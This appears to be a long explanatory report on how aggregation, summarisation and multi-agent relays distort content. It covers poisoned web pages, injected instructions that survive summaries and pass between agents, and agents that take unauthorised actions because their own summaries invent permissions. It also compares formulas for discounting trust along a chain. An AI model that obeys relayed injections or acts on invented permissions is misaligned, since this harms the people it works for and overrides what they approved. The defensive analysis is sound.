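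Careful wording does not fully solve this. Alyukov and colleagues found 30 answers that cited a Pravda site without supporting its claim. Only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and a third of them treated it as one side of "conflicting reports", which gives a false story credibility it did not have before. Some developers now exclude the network from their training data, as *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports for a multilingual European model.

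### One page on a personal website

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed that a single web page can be enough to get a false claim into AI answers. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool* (2026) recounts that Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article for a personal website. The article ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, cited a championship that doesn't exist, and put Germain first. Within 24 hours ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the ranking. Anthropic's Claude was not fooled, according to Futurism.

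At first, some chatbots noted that the page might be a joke. After Germain added a line saying it was not satire, they seemed to take it more seriously for a while. A second invented ranking, of traffic officers who hula-hoop, also worked.

The models repeated the claim within a day of the page's appearance, which suggests that they found it through live search, because developers don't normally retrain a model that quickly. Schneier (2026) discusses the case, but the title, *Poisoning AI Training Data*, suggests that the models had learned the claim in training. The difference affects the remedy, because a search engine can drop a page as soon as someone reports it, but a developer can't easily remove one from a finished model.

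The test is an anecdote with no success rate, and Germain chose a topic with no competing sources, an extreme data void. But the same weakness also affects commercial questions. A search consultant told the BBC that a company could publish a list of the best waterproof shoes that ranks its own brand first and expect Google and ChatGPT to cite it. The consultant gave Google's AI results for hair transplant clinics in Turkey as an existing example.

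Readers of Germain's page could see that he had awarded himself first place. Gemini repeated the claim without naming a source, as the BBC text republished by the Namibian Sun (2026) notes, so its users lost the most useful clue to the claim's credibility. They also couldn't tell that the page was only a day old. They saw a statement from a company whose search engine they already used.

Press coverage soon added other sources on the subject. By February 25 a reader of Schneier's weblog had asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, the same question. Grok still named Germain as the champion but described the article as a deliberate fake. Few false claims get that much publicity, and a wrong batch number on a valve recall almost certainly would not.

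### Answers that cite an AI-written encyclopedia

AI systems now write some of the sources that other AI systems cite. In October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that its models write and edit. DigiBangla Tech's *ChatGPT Now References XAI’s Grokipedia in Responses* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the Guardian had found nine citations of Grokipedia in a little over a dozen answers from ChatGPT running GPT-5.2. Grokipedia content also appeared in Claude's answers, according to heise online's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia*. The search company Ahrefs counted more than 263,000 appearances in ChatGPT, according to Storyboard18, but Grokipedia was still a minor source overall.

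Much of Grokipedia's text comes from Wikipedia. Researchers at Trinity College Dublin and Technological University Dublin compared nearly 18,000 pairs of articles and found that many Grokipedia entries closely resembled Wikipedia's, while a substantial subset differed markedly in style, sourcing and political leaning. A citation to Grokipedia could therefore point to a paragraph that human editors have checked or to one that no person has reviewed, and the URL doesn't indicate which.

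Grokipedia can also turn personal claims into encyclopedia content by citing people's own websites. A writer for Prospect found that 23 of the 98 citations in Grokipedia's article about him led to his own website, compared with 3 of 29 on Wikipedia, which discourages people from serving as sources about themselves. Germain's false ranking also appeared on a personal website.

In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, the researcher Renée DiResta traces one false claim through such a chain. Grokipedia's original entry about her falsely accused her team at Stanford of censoring 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. The claim came from a political commentator. Another writer included it in 68 pages of written testimony to Congress, and it then reached Grokipedia. Nobody needed to produce new evidence at any step. A chatbot that cited the entry would have presented the commentator's accusation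 as a statement from an encyclopedia, supported by a congressional record.

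## What copying, extraction and summarisation do to content

Parties in an aggregation chain handle content differently. A trade site that copies a manufacturer's recall notice word for word keeps its batch numbers, but a summarising model writes new sentences and may get the numbers wrong. Most steps in the chain do one or more of six things to the content.

| Hop | Wording | Attribution | Signature | Injected instruction |
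|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copying | Stays the same | Stays if the copier includes it | Stays valid if the copier includes it | Survives |
| Extraction | Stays mostly the same, without layout or styling | May disappear with the rest of the page | Fails | Usually survives, and hidden text starts to look ordinary |
| Selection and ranking | Stays the same in the chosen passages | Usually stays, as a link | Stays valid for whole items but not for excerpts | Survives in any passage that makes the selection |
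| Summarising | Changes | Depends on the model | Fails | Depends on the model |
| Translating | Changes | Usually stays | Fails | Probably survives in the new language |
| Combining sources | Changes | May end up on the wrong statement | Covers single sources, never the result | Can spread from one source to the whole answer |

One service often does several of these things. An AI search tool, for example, selects pages, extracts their text and combines it into one answer, but the user sees only one step. The entry on translated injections is an inference from the fact that a faithful translator keeps the meaning of every sentence, including a planted one.

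A digital signature matches one exact sequence of characters, so it fails if any hop changes the text. The failure doesn't show whether the change mattered, because an honest translation and a malicious edit both break the signature.

### Copying, extraction and selection

Planted text usually survives copying and extraction. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) describes a method for tracing an AI agent to its owner by planting harmless markers in content the agent reads. Ordinary extraction programs kept almost all the markers. Language models dropped more when extracting content, but each marker in the published results still survived more than 60% of the time. Those results appear to cover only the eight most durable of 30 markers, so they show how well text survives when it is chosen for durability, as an attacker's would be.

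Selecting part of a text leaves the wording alone but can change what a reader concludes. A search extract might include the manufacturer's request to stop using its valves but omit the batch numbers. Every word would still be the manufacturer's, yet the factory's purchasing agent could cancel orders for sound valves. Anyone who can affect the search ranking therefore has some influence over what the agent reads, even without writing any of it.

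### Whether an injection survives a summary

A summariser selects which parts of a page to keep, so it may drop an injection or pass it on. Wang (2026), in *Kill-Chain Canaries*, measured how often each happens by putting a unique code in every injection and tracking it through four stages. The first agent receives the code, for instance in a web page, and writes it into a memory shared with a second agent. The second agent reads the code there and puts it in an outgoing message. A test that records only the last stage can't show whether the first agent removed the injection or the second agent refused to obey it.

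Wang made 950 runs in March and April 2026 with five models. The agents had to summarise material and send a report to a supervisor, and the injections were meant to make them send another report to an attacker. For comparison, 256 runs contained no injection. In the relay test, the first agent read a poisoned web page and wrote a summary of it for the second.

| Summarising model | Runs | Runs in which the code survived the summary |
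|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 | 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 | 0 |

Whenever the summary included the code, the second agent sent it to the attacker, so the outcome depended on the summariser. If the summariser treats the injected instruction as one of the page's points, the next agent reads it in another agent's notes, without the suspicious page around it. Leaving the instruction out protects later agents from that injection, even one that would have followed it.

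The same model can behave differently depending on its position in the chain. In a small follow-up with poisoned PDF files, Wang paired different models and ran each pair three times. No injection got through when Claude Haiku wrote the notes and GPT-4o-mini read them, but when they swapped places, Claude Haiku carried out the injection in two of the three runs. Wang suggests that the model filters the notes it writes but trusts those it inherits. The route also mattered for DeepSeek, which ignored all 24 injections that were already in its memory when the task began but obeyed all 8 that arrived in a tool's response.

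Wang recommends, based on these results, that developers put a model with a verified record at every point where one agent writes for another. This is sensible as one precaution among several, but the evidence is too thin to treat a summariser as a reliable filter. By Wang's own estimate, zero survivals in 40 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to 8%, and an attacker who comments on thousands of pages needs only a few successes. The same statistical method gives a lower limit of about 68% for 8 survivals in 8 runs, so it would also be an overstatement to say that content always survives in those cases. Developers have since replaced all five models with newer ones, and there seems to be no published replication on the models of late 2026.

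The injections were also blunt, undisguised commands, and every run used the same kind of task. An attacker who expected a filter would make the injection resemble the page's real content, like the extra question in Howard's algebra quiz or the false claims that survived rewriting in the tests by Graf and colleagues. A summariser that reliably dropped the stranger's order to change supplier might still keep the claim that the recall covers batches 341 to 400.

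If a summariser rewords an instruction and omits the tracking code, Wang's method counts the injection as filtered even though the instruction remains. A surviving code also doesn't show that the injection worked. When GPT-4o-mini played both roles in the PDF test, the code reached the second agent in all three runs with visible injections, but that agent never acted on the injection. Wang tentatively suggests that the first agent had paraphrased the instruction until it no longer read as a command. Wang also reports checking all 22 compromised text runs by hand for false positives, but the paper's results by scenario list 49, and the difference is unexplained.

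Wang also tried four defences: a keyword filter on what agents write to memory, a second model that checks outgoing queries, markings around tool results, and all three together. None of them ever stopped GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek from relaying an injection from a web page, but no attack succeeded in the 12 PDF runs that used the keyword filter. Wang attributes the failures to a mismatch between each defence and the route the injection took. This doesn't explain the keyword filter's mixed results, because the injection passed through a memory write in both the web page and PDF tests.

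A summariser can refuse to follow an injected instruction and still pass it on in the summary. Khodayari and colleagues checked whether each model followed the injected instruction instead of summarising the page, and whether it pointed the injection out. Neither check shows whether the instruction reached the summary's next reader. A summary that quotes an instruction to warn about it also delivers it to whatever reads the summary. This could have happened with the list of untrusted instructions that Saxton's model produced.

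Instructions can travel between agents in files as well as in summaries. In *CARI* (2026), an injected instruction passed through five successive coding agents in the files that each agent created for the next. This happened with all three models tested.

### Permissions that nobody gave

Summaries can also contain instructions that no attacker planted. A model can hold only a limited amount of text, so an agent on a long task periodically summarises its progress, discards most of the history and continues from the summary. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) examined whether these summaries misstate what the agent may do. Each test task included a record of which actions the agent could take freely, which needed approval and which were forbidden.

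On a fresh set of tasks, the summaries for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, contained false restrictions in 1.2% of cases and false permissions in 0.1%. For gpt-oss-20b, another small open model, the rates were 2.4% and 1.3%. The true rates may be higher, because Chu's two AI readers examined only summaries that a simple program had flagged, and human readers who checked a sample found more problems than the AI readers did.

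In one case, a named person had approved a rename and then withdrawn the approval, but the summary still reported a conditional approval. An agent continuing from that summary made the change in two of four runs, but in none of four when Chu replaced the sentence with neutral filler. Across 120 runs on the held-out tasks, replacing false permissions in this way cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7. Chu decided to pool those runs only after seeing the results, and a later set showed a smaller fall, from 17 to 11 of 48.

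False restrictions had less effect. In the test Chu planned in advance, agents asked for confirmation in 126 of 148 runs with the original summary and 119 of 148 with the false restriction removed, a difference small enough to be chance. Many of these restrictions seem to have come from a vague line in the agent's instructions saying that some actions needed approval. When Chu replaced that line with a sentence explaining where such requirements come from, false restrictions fell from 1.8% of summaries to 0.3% on new tasks.

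These rates are low, but a false permission in a summary can still mislead the agent. Under the rule that a hop cannot add authority, the summary can't approve anything on the user's behalf. But the agent reads the false permission in its own notes as a report of what the user approved, and by then it has discarded the messages that would show otherwise. The factory's agent could turn "the manager is considering a new supplier" into "the manager has approved a new supplier" with no stranger involved.

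*Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software that surrounds a model, recommends restoring the person's words and measured facts verbatim after a summary. Software can do this by storing the original messages separately, up to a size limit. A purchasing agent's software, for example, would keep the manager's instructions and the list of batch numbers outside the summary.

### How facts drift under repeated rewriting

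When several hops rewrite a text, each starts from the previous version and can add errors. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had models translate short English passages into another language and back 100 times. In one passage, a lorry driver was fined after a load of slabs fell and wrote off a passing £50,000 car. In the version after ten rounds through Thai, a bus had received a $50,000 fine over a large rock. In the version after 100 rounds, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation, and there had been an explosion.

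The researchers split each version into single statements and had another model check them against the original. By their measure of average decline, news articles lost accuracy about five times as fast when translated through Thai as through French. They attribute the difference partly to how much of each language was in the models' training data. In the worst chain, which passed through four languages in every round, only about 5% of statements still matched the original after ten rounds. Those ten rounds involved 50 translations, far more than an ordinary news item goes through.

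Rephrasing in English also caused steady losses, even though the researchers told the models to preserve the full meaning. Stricter instructions and a lower temperature, the setting that controls randomness in word choice, reduced the losses. With almost no randomness, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. The models had only seven to nine billion parameters, so the results are a poor guide to stronger models.

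A stronger model can do much better at plain relaying. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, gave models short briefs containing twelve facts, such as names, quantities and deadlines, and had them restate the whole brief at each of six hops. A strong commercial model kept at least 97.3% of the facts in all five formats tested. A model with 1.5 billion parameters kept 61% to 82%, depending on the format. Both models did best with a plain instruction to keep every fact and copy numbers and names exactly, which led the strong model to keep 100% of the facts and the weak one 82%.

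However, accurate relaying also preserves errors, so it protects a text's credibility only if the text was right when it entered the hop. In chains run by the weak model, Zeng replaced one person's name with a wrong one after the third hop. The wrong name was still there three hops later in 83% to 100% of chains, depending on the format. Nothing else in the brief revealed the mistake, so no model could have corrected it from the text alone. Nor could a model correct a false batch number that way once it had entered the summary.

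Strong models lose much more when they have to reorganise a long document. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models on documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, crystallography and recipes. A model made an edit, such as splitting a ledger by category, and was then told to undo it. A perfect model would return the original, so any difference was damage. After 20 such steps, the three best models, among the most capable available in April 2026, had lost an average of 25% of the content. The average across all 19 was 50%.

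The damage came from a few serious errors that the models did not point out. Short tests were poor predictors of this damage, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 both scored about 91% after two steps but only 48% and 64% after 20. Giving four of the models tools for editing files and running code made the final results slightly worse. Python code was the only one of the 52 fields in which most models preserved nearly everything.

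Zeng and Laban and colleagues tested different tasks, which may explain why their results look contradictory. Zeng's models copied a dozen facts from a short message, whereas Laban's restructured thousands of words while also being given irrelevant documents on the same topic. Laban's results fit Zeng's argument that severe loss requires either a weak model or a task that transforms the content. Neither experiment tested summarisation, which requires leaving things out, so a summariser may drop the batch numbers even when it follows its instructions.

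Other studies suggest that fine details are lost first. *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026) put medical notes through five rounds of rephrasing. Models trained on the rewritten notes predicted hospital readmission as well as before, but became gradually worse at assigning diagnosis codes, which depend on small clinical details. A valve recall is more like diagnosis coding, because its usefulness depends on a few exact numbers.

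Passing on conclusions also seems to cause losses. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) found a loss with all six models tested when agents had to work something out and leave notes for a successor. In *Hallucination Cascade* (2026), false content increased as the meaning drifted along a chain of agents, but barely changed in chains that retained most of the intermediate information. This correlation doesn't prove that retaining more would prevent the errors, but it supports letting later agents see the original text alongside the summary where there is room.

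### Wrong and missing attribution

AI answers often get a statement's source wrong even when the statement is accurate. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated 2,709 answers to news questions in mid-2025. The answers came from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and 45% had at least one significant problem. Sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, compared with 20% for accuracy.

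Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing figure. It had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. The other three averaged about 18%. Gemini often named a broadcaster as its source but linked to a different organisation or to nothing at all. The journalists had asked each assistant to use their own broadcaster's material where possible. The EBU thinks this may have prompted some of the false credits, so ordinary questions might produce fewer of them.

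Attribution can be lost as a claim passes through several sources. When Radio France asked Gemini about a gesture by Elon Musk, Gemini stated as fact that the gesture was part of an appeal to extremist groups. It credited a Wikipedia page but gave no link. The Wikipedia page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and cited a paywalled article in Le Monde. The claim began as somebody's opinion, but it reached the user with no indication of whose opinion it was.

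The study also found citations that did not support the statements next to them. Evaluators at Yle, the Finnish broadcaster, called these "ceremonial citations", and observed that assistants presented blogs and social media posts alongside established news organisations without indicating any difference in credibility. An agent that counted links as evidence would trust such an answer too much.

In the BBC's part of the study, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. The EBU does not appear to have published a newer edition, so these figures describe products well over a year old.

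Syndication creates a different problem, because a citation can point to a real article on the wrong site. *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published by the Columbia Journalism Review, describes a February 2025 test of eight AI search tools by Columbia University's Tow Center. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. They chose excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original in the first three results.

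The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3, and most of Grok 3's links led to error pages. Their answers rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles, but only 15 of its 200 answers indicated low confidence. The researchers ran each query once and chose a narrow task, so the percentages don't show how often people get wrong citations in normal use.

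Several tools cited copies on sites such as Yahoo News and AOL. Perplexity had a partnership with the Texas Tribune, but its paid version still cited syndicated copies of Tribune articles in three of ten answers, and its free version once cited an unofficial copy. Citing a copy can matter even if the copy was accurate when it was published. If the purchasing agent follows a link to a copy to check the recall, it reaches the aggregator's page, with the stranger's comment still underneath, and may miss a correction the manufacturer has since made to its own notice.

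Publishers can unintentionally contribute to the problem by blocking AI crawlers, which can leave only copies available, on sites they don't control. USA Today blocked ChatGPT's crawler, but CJR reports that ChatGPT still cited a Yahoo News copy of one of its articles.

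## Formulas for lowering trust along a chain

Suppose the factory roughly estimates that, in the recall chain, the trade site passes a notice on faithfully 99% of the time, the aggregator 95%, the scraper 90% and the summarising model 95%. (These figures are only illustrative.) People have proposed several rules for combining such figures into one judgment about the summary, the oldest in the seventeenth century. On this chain, the rules give results from 0.41 to 0.90. Much of the difference comes from what they assume happens to a text when a hop fails.

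### Successive witnesses

John Locke argued in *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) that when a report passes from person to person, "each remove weakens the force of the proof". He was generalizing from a rule in English courts, which accepted an attested copy of a record as proof, but not a copy of a copy, however credible the people who vouched for it. If a claim rests on only one witness, Locke argued, hundreds of later citations can't make it more probable than that witness did.

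This last point doesn't hold if a later writer adds new evidence, for example if the trade site's editor phones the manufacturer about a misprint.

George Hooper's *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony*, published anonymously in 1699, calculated how quickly proof weakens, which Locke had not done, and expressed the rate in money. If a reporter who is five-sixths reliable brings news of a £1,200 gift, the news is worth £1,000. If an equally reliable second reporter repeats it from the first, it is worth five-sixths of that, about £833, and after a third it is worth about £694. After n reporters of reliability r, the remaining certainty is r^n.

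Hooper noticed that this calculation is the same as finding the present value of money due in n years. At 6% interest, money due in 12 years is worth half its face value today, so a report loses half its certainty after 12 reporters if each is 100/106 reliable. If each is 100/101 reliable, it takes 70 reporters.

Hooper rated reporters on their honesty and on their ability to understand and remember a report. How fast certainty falls depends heavily on how people pass the report on. Hooper supposed that certainty halves in 240 years in oral tradition, but gave a figure of 7,000 to 14,000 years for a single line of written copies, each lasting a century or two.

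When the hops have different reliabilities, the factory multiplies them: 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.80. If the hops fail independently, this product is the probability that all four handled the notice faithfully.

A summary with an error somewhere may still have the batch numbers right. Hooper reasoned that if a report has six details and an error is equally likely to fall on any of them, someone who is 5/6 sure of the whole report can be 35/36 sure of a particular detail. Similarly, a product of 0.80 for a notice with six details gives about 0.97 for the batch numbers. But this works only for accidental errors, because a stranger who wants the factory to cancel the wrong orders will deliberately change the batch numbers.

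The product also gives odd results for long chains. Hooper took half certainty to mean an even bet on whether the report is true. On that reading, a report that had passed through 62 reporters at 100/106 each would have only a 3% chance of being true. But a long line of careless reporters makes a report worthless as evidence without making it likely to be false.

### Noisy transmission of a yes-or-no claim

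A standard model of a noisy communication channel avoids this problem. Take a single yes-or-no question, such as whether the recall covers batch 320, and suppose that each hop reverses the answer with probability e. Let a be the probability that the answer is right when it reaches a hop. It leaves the hop right if it was right and the hop preserved it, or if it was wrong and the hop reversed it, so the new probability is a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. Each hop therefore shrinks the gap between a and one half by a factor of 1 − 2e. If the answer starts out right, its accuracy after n hops is

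(1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2

With a 5% error rate at each of four hops, accuracy is 0.83. Multiplying the reliabilities would give 0.81, slightly less, because it doesn't count cases where reversals cancel out. As the chain gets longer, accuracy falls towards one half, which is no better than guessing.

The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the evidence. It is how often the agent would read "recalled" if the batch had been recalled, divided by how often it would read "recalled" if the batch had not been. After one hop the ratio is 0.95/0.05, or 19. After four hops it is 4.8, so the evidence has lost about three-quarters of its strength, although the accuracy has dropped only from 0.95 to 0.83.

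The probability that the batch is recalled also depends on what the factory believed beforehand, so it is not the same as the report's accuracy. If one batch in ten is normally faulty, the odds start at 1 to 9. A report then raises the probability of a recall to 68% after one hop, but to only 35% after four.

Real hops omit true items and add false ones at different rates. Suppose a summariser drops 10% of the recalled batches from its list but wrongly adds only 1% of the others. If batch 320 is on the list, the odds that it is recalled go up 90-fold. If it is missing, they go down only about tenfold. An agent that used one error rate for both would put too little weight on what the summary includes and too much on what it leaves out.

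For a question with many possible answers, such as which batch number the notice gave first, a second error will rarely restore the right one. If there are k possible answers and a failing hop is equally likely to pass on any of the wrong ones, the accuracy after n hops is

1/k + (1 − 1/k)(1 − ke/(k − 1))^n

With 100 possible answers, a 5% error rate and four hops, this gives 0.81, the same as the product to two decimal places. The product is therefore a good approximation for names and numbers in short chains.

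All these formulas assume that each hop adds an independent chance of error, but this is often untrue of language models. When Mohamed and colleagues removed almost all randomness from repeated rephrasing, accuracy dipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. Applying the first round's error rate to every later round would have greatly overestimated the loss of accuracy by the hundredth.

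### Moving belief into uncertainty

A single probability can't distinguish strong, evenly balanced evidence from no evidence. *An Algebra for Assessing Trust in Authentication Chains* (Jøsang, 2017) separates the two by dividing an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. Strong, evenly balanced evidence might give 0.5 belief and 0.5 disbelief, while no evidence gives an uncertainty of 1.

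Jøsang applies this to chains of certificates, in which each signer vouches for the next signer's key. A reader has to judge whether a key belongs to its supposed owner and, separately, whether that owner reliably judges other people's keys. An aggregator similarly needs separate ratings for how accurately it copies articles and how well it chooses them, since it may copy bad articles perfectly.

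Discounting lowers confidence in a claim at each hop by a factor that reflects that hop's reliability. In Jøsang's version, the reader scales down a source's belief and disbelief by that factor and moves the rest to uncertainty. Lost belief becomes uncertainty rather than disbelief because an unreliable source gives the reader no reason to think the claim is false.

*Trust Revision for Conflicting Sources* (Jøsang, Ivanovska and Muller, 2015) gives a numerical example. A reader's opinion of an adviser is 0.20 trust, 0.40 distrust and 0.40 uncertainty. The base rate, which is the probability of trusting such an adviser before seeing any evidence, is 0.75. Counting three-quarters of the uncertainty as trust gives a factor of 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50. The adviser's opinion of some claim is 0.45 belief, 0.35 disbelief and 0.20 uncertainty. The reader multiplies the belief and disbelief by this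 factor, which lowers them to 0.225 and 0.175 and raises uncertainty to 0.60.

The reader turns this into a probability using a base rate for the claim itself. If the base rate is 0.25, the adviser's opinion gives a probability of 0.50 and the reader's gives 0.375. Discounting moves the reader's probability back towards the 0.25 the claim would have had without the advice.

In the recall case, suppose the manufacturer is certain that batch 320 is faulty. After four discounts, the factory has a belief of 0.80, an uncertainty of 0.20 and no disbelief. With a base rate of one faulty batch in ten, the probability of a recall is 82%.

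With the same four reliabilities and base rate, the noisy-transmission formula gives a probability of only 33%. The results differ because the noise model treats a failing hop as reversing the answer, while Jøsang's treats it as leaving the reader with no information. Reversals produce many false alarms because nine batches in ten are sound. Scrapers and summarisers probably seldom invent a batch number by accident, so 82% is the better estimate for ordinary faults. But a stranger who wants to widen the recall invents batch numbers on purpose. If every failure in the chain falsely reported a recall, the probability would be 36%.

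Base rates also create a loophole. If the factory knows nothing about a relaying service but believes that 99% of such services are reliable, the discount factor is 0.99. After four unknown services in a row, the agent's belief in the recall would still be 0.96, even though the agent has no record of the services that relayed it. An attacker could exploit this by setting up a new service. The factory would be safer using a low base rate for services it has never dealt with.

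Under Jøsang's rule, a reader who completely distrusts a source discards its claim. A reader using the noise formula would instead believe the opposite of the claim, because a hop that always reverses the answer is perfectly informative. Discarding the claim works better against an attacker, who may tell the truth whenever it helps.

Little evidence exists for choosing between discounting rules. Jøsang and colleagues acknowledge that the field has no benchmark for comparing them and that the value of long chains of trust is debatable.

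### The lowest level in the chain

In the 1970s Kenneth Biba, of the MITRE Corporation, devised rules to stop unreliable data from contaminating reliable data inside a computer. Every program and piece of data has an integrity level. Under Biba's low-water-mark policy, a program that reads data from a lower level drops to that level. In the notation of a Purdue University lecture, the program's new level is min(i(s), i(o)), where i(s) is the program's current level and i(o) is the data's level. Anything the program then modifies drops in the same way.

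Under the weakest-link rule, a chain is trusted no more than its least trusted member. In the recall chain, the aggregator's page gets the lowest level because anyone can write on it. The scraper drops to that level when it reads the page, followed by the summarising model and then the purchasing agent. Careful handling by the later programs doesn't raise the level again. Applied to the four illustrative reliabilities instead of levels, the rule gives 0.90, the scraper's figure.

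Biba's policies require different degrees of trust in programs. Under the ring policy, programs keep their level whatever they read, because the policy assumes they process their input correctly. A language model doesn't meet this condition, since text in its input can change what it does. The low-water-mark policy requires only that a program not introduce bad information itself, though it may pick some up from what it reads. Language models only partly meet this condition, because a summariser can get a batch number wrong even when no outsider has tampered with its input. The factory can allow for such errors by giving the model a starting level below the top.

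Dorothy Denning showed in 1976 that labels can form a lattice rather than a single ranking. In a lattice, any two labels have one well-defined combination. For instance, a label could list everyone who might have written part of a text, and a program that combined two texts would merge their lists. The recall notice's label would start as "manufacturer", become "manufacturer and trade site" after one hop, and become "anyone" at the aggregator.

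*Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) defines five trust levels for AI agents. From lowest to highest, they are tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. Data from several sources takes the lowest level among them. If the purchasing agent combined a signed response from the manufacturer's server with the scraped summary, the result would count as untrusted tool output.

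Chinaei's ladder mixes authority and integrity, two of the questions an agent should keep separate. It ranks system instructions above user input because they have more authority, even though a stranger is no more likely to have altered the user's message. It ranks the lower levels by integrity. This may do little harm in Chinaei's system, but a developer who read the whole ladder as a scale of integrity would misunderstand the top two levels.

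*Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) applies the weakest-link rule to claims in AI-written knowledge bases. It points out that US evidence law has a similar rule, which requires every link in a chain of hearsay to qualify separately.

### Damping by link distance

To help search engines judge pages that nobody had checked, Gyöngyi, Garcia-Molina and Pedersen (2004) proposed in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* that experts check a small set of pages and a program then pass trust from the good ones along their links, since good pages seldom link to bad ones.

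In the researchers' example of a seven-page web, every page within two links of a checked good page was good. A third of the pages within three links were bad, because a good page had linked to spam. They therefore suggested multiplying trust at each link by a factor β less than one, so a page two links away scores β². They also suggested dividing a page's trust among the pages it links to, because people who post hundreds of links probably check each one less carefully. In a test on 31 million sites, fewer than 200 checked sites were enough to filter spam from a significant part of the web.

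If the manufacturer's page scores 1, the summary four hops away scores 0.41 when β is 0.8 and 0.81 when β is 0.95. Because somebody chooses β, the score is useful for ranking pages but can't serve as a probability. Gyöngyi and colleagues consider a true probability an ideal that is very hard to reach in practice, and note that a correct ranking would still be useful.

Another reason TrustRank fits aggregation chains badly is that the links point back toward the source. The aggregator links to the trade site, which links to the manufacturer. If experts had approved the aggregator, the trade site would receive less trust than the aggregator, and the manufacturer would receive the least, even though it wrote the notice.

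Gyöngyi and colleagues also describe an exception. On a good message board with no moderator, spammers can post innocent-looking messages that link to their own pages, and the board then passes some of its trust to the spam. The recall page has a similar problem, because a single score for the whole page can't separate the article from the stranger's comment below it.

Researchers still use damping by distance. *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation* (Wu and Konstantinidis, 2026) uses it to share out blame. When a member of the network misbehaves, the members who vouched for it lose reputation, and those who vouched for the vouchers lose less. This seems a better use of distance, because members further back had less control over the misbehavior.

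### Accidental errors and attacks

The five rules give these results on the same chain:

| Rule | Calculation | Result for the summary | Effect of a failing hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | Multiply the four reliabilities | 0.80 | It damages the text |
| Noisy transmission | Multiply the four values of 1 − 2e, add 1, halve | 0.82 | It reverses the answer |
| Jøsang's discounting | Scale belief by each reliability and add the rest to uncertainty | Belief 0.80, uncertainty 0.20 | It leaves the reader without information |
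| Minimum | Take the lowest reliability | 0.90 | It matters only if it is the weakest hop |
| Damping | Raise β to the number of hops (β = 0.8) | 0.41 | Every hop costs the same, whether it fails or not |

Multiplying the reliabilities assumes that the hops fail independently. Without that assumption, the four reliabilities give only a range for how often the chain is faithful. If no two hops fail on the same text, the failure rates add up to 21% and the chain is faithful 79% of the time. If the other hops fail only on texts that the scraper also damages, the chain is faithful 90% of the time. The minimum rule gives the top of this range, so when applied to probabilities it is the most optimistic estimate the figures allow, despite its reputation for caution.

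Multiplying the reliabilities of the hops is often reasonable for accidental errors, because errors such as a scraper losing part of a table and a summariser misreading a digit are mostly independent. But two hops that run the same model may make the same mistake on the same sentence, which brings the chain's true reliability closer to that of its least reliable hop.

Multiplying the reliabilities of the hops can greatly overstate how reliable the chain is under attack. The factory would measure each hop on ordinary texts, few of which are under attack. Suppose strangers attack one page in a thousand and always succeed. Including these cases lowers the chain's average reliability only from 0.804 to 0.803, but the reliability on an attacked page is zero. The product is an average over pages, so its two or three decimal places don't make it accurate for a page an attacker has chosen.

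The attacker also chooses which hop to attack. Improving the trade site's reliability from 0.99 to 1 would raise the product from 0.80 to 0.81, but the stranger would still post a comment on the aggregator's page. The minimum rule handles this better because improving other hops can't compensate for an open comment box.

However, the minimum rule takes no account of how risks accumulate. Suppose each hop has a probability q of being open to attack. If the hops are independent, the chance that at least one of n hops is open is

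1 − (1 − q)^n

When q is 2%, the risk is 7.8% for four hops and 33% for twenty. The minimum rule gives both chains a risk of 2%, the same as a single hop. An attacker who can try only one hop does have a 2% chance of success, but an attacker who can probe every hop needs only one of them to be vulnerable.

This calculation also assumes that the hops are compromised independently. If all four run on the same hosting service, a single break-in could compromise all of them, and the total risk would be closer to 2%. If no two are ever compromised at the same time, the total is 8%. q is much harder to measure than an ordinary error rate because it depends on how much somebody wants to get in. A valve recall might attract no attackers for years and then attract several when a competitor stands to gain.

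### Why the number of hops is a poor measure

Damping with one fixed factor amounts to counting hops, which can rank a less reliable chain above a more reliable one. Suppose six mirror sites pass on the recall notice unchanged, together with the manufacturer's digital signature, and the factory confirms from the signature that the last copy has the manufacturer's exact words. With β at 0.8, this copy would score only 0.26. A copy rewritten by a single unknown service that kept no record of its changes would score 0.80, even if it had lost every batch number.

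In the rewriting experiments too, what each hop did to the text mattered more than the number of hops. Over the same six hops, Zeng's strong model kept far more of the facts than the weak one. Laban and colleagues found that two models performed about equally after two steps but very differently after 20.

It is also unclear what counts as a hop. An AI search tool that does several jobs could be one hop or three. Its developer could shorten the chain by merging two programs into one, without changing the output. An attacker who controls a hop can leave steps out of the record, so a short recorded chain may be incomplete.

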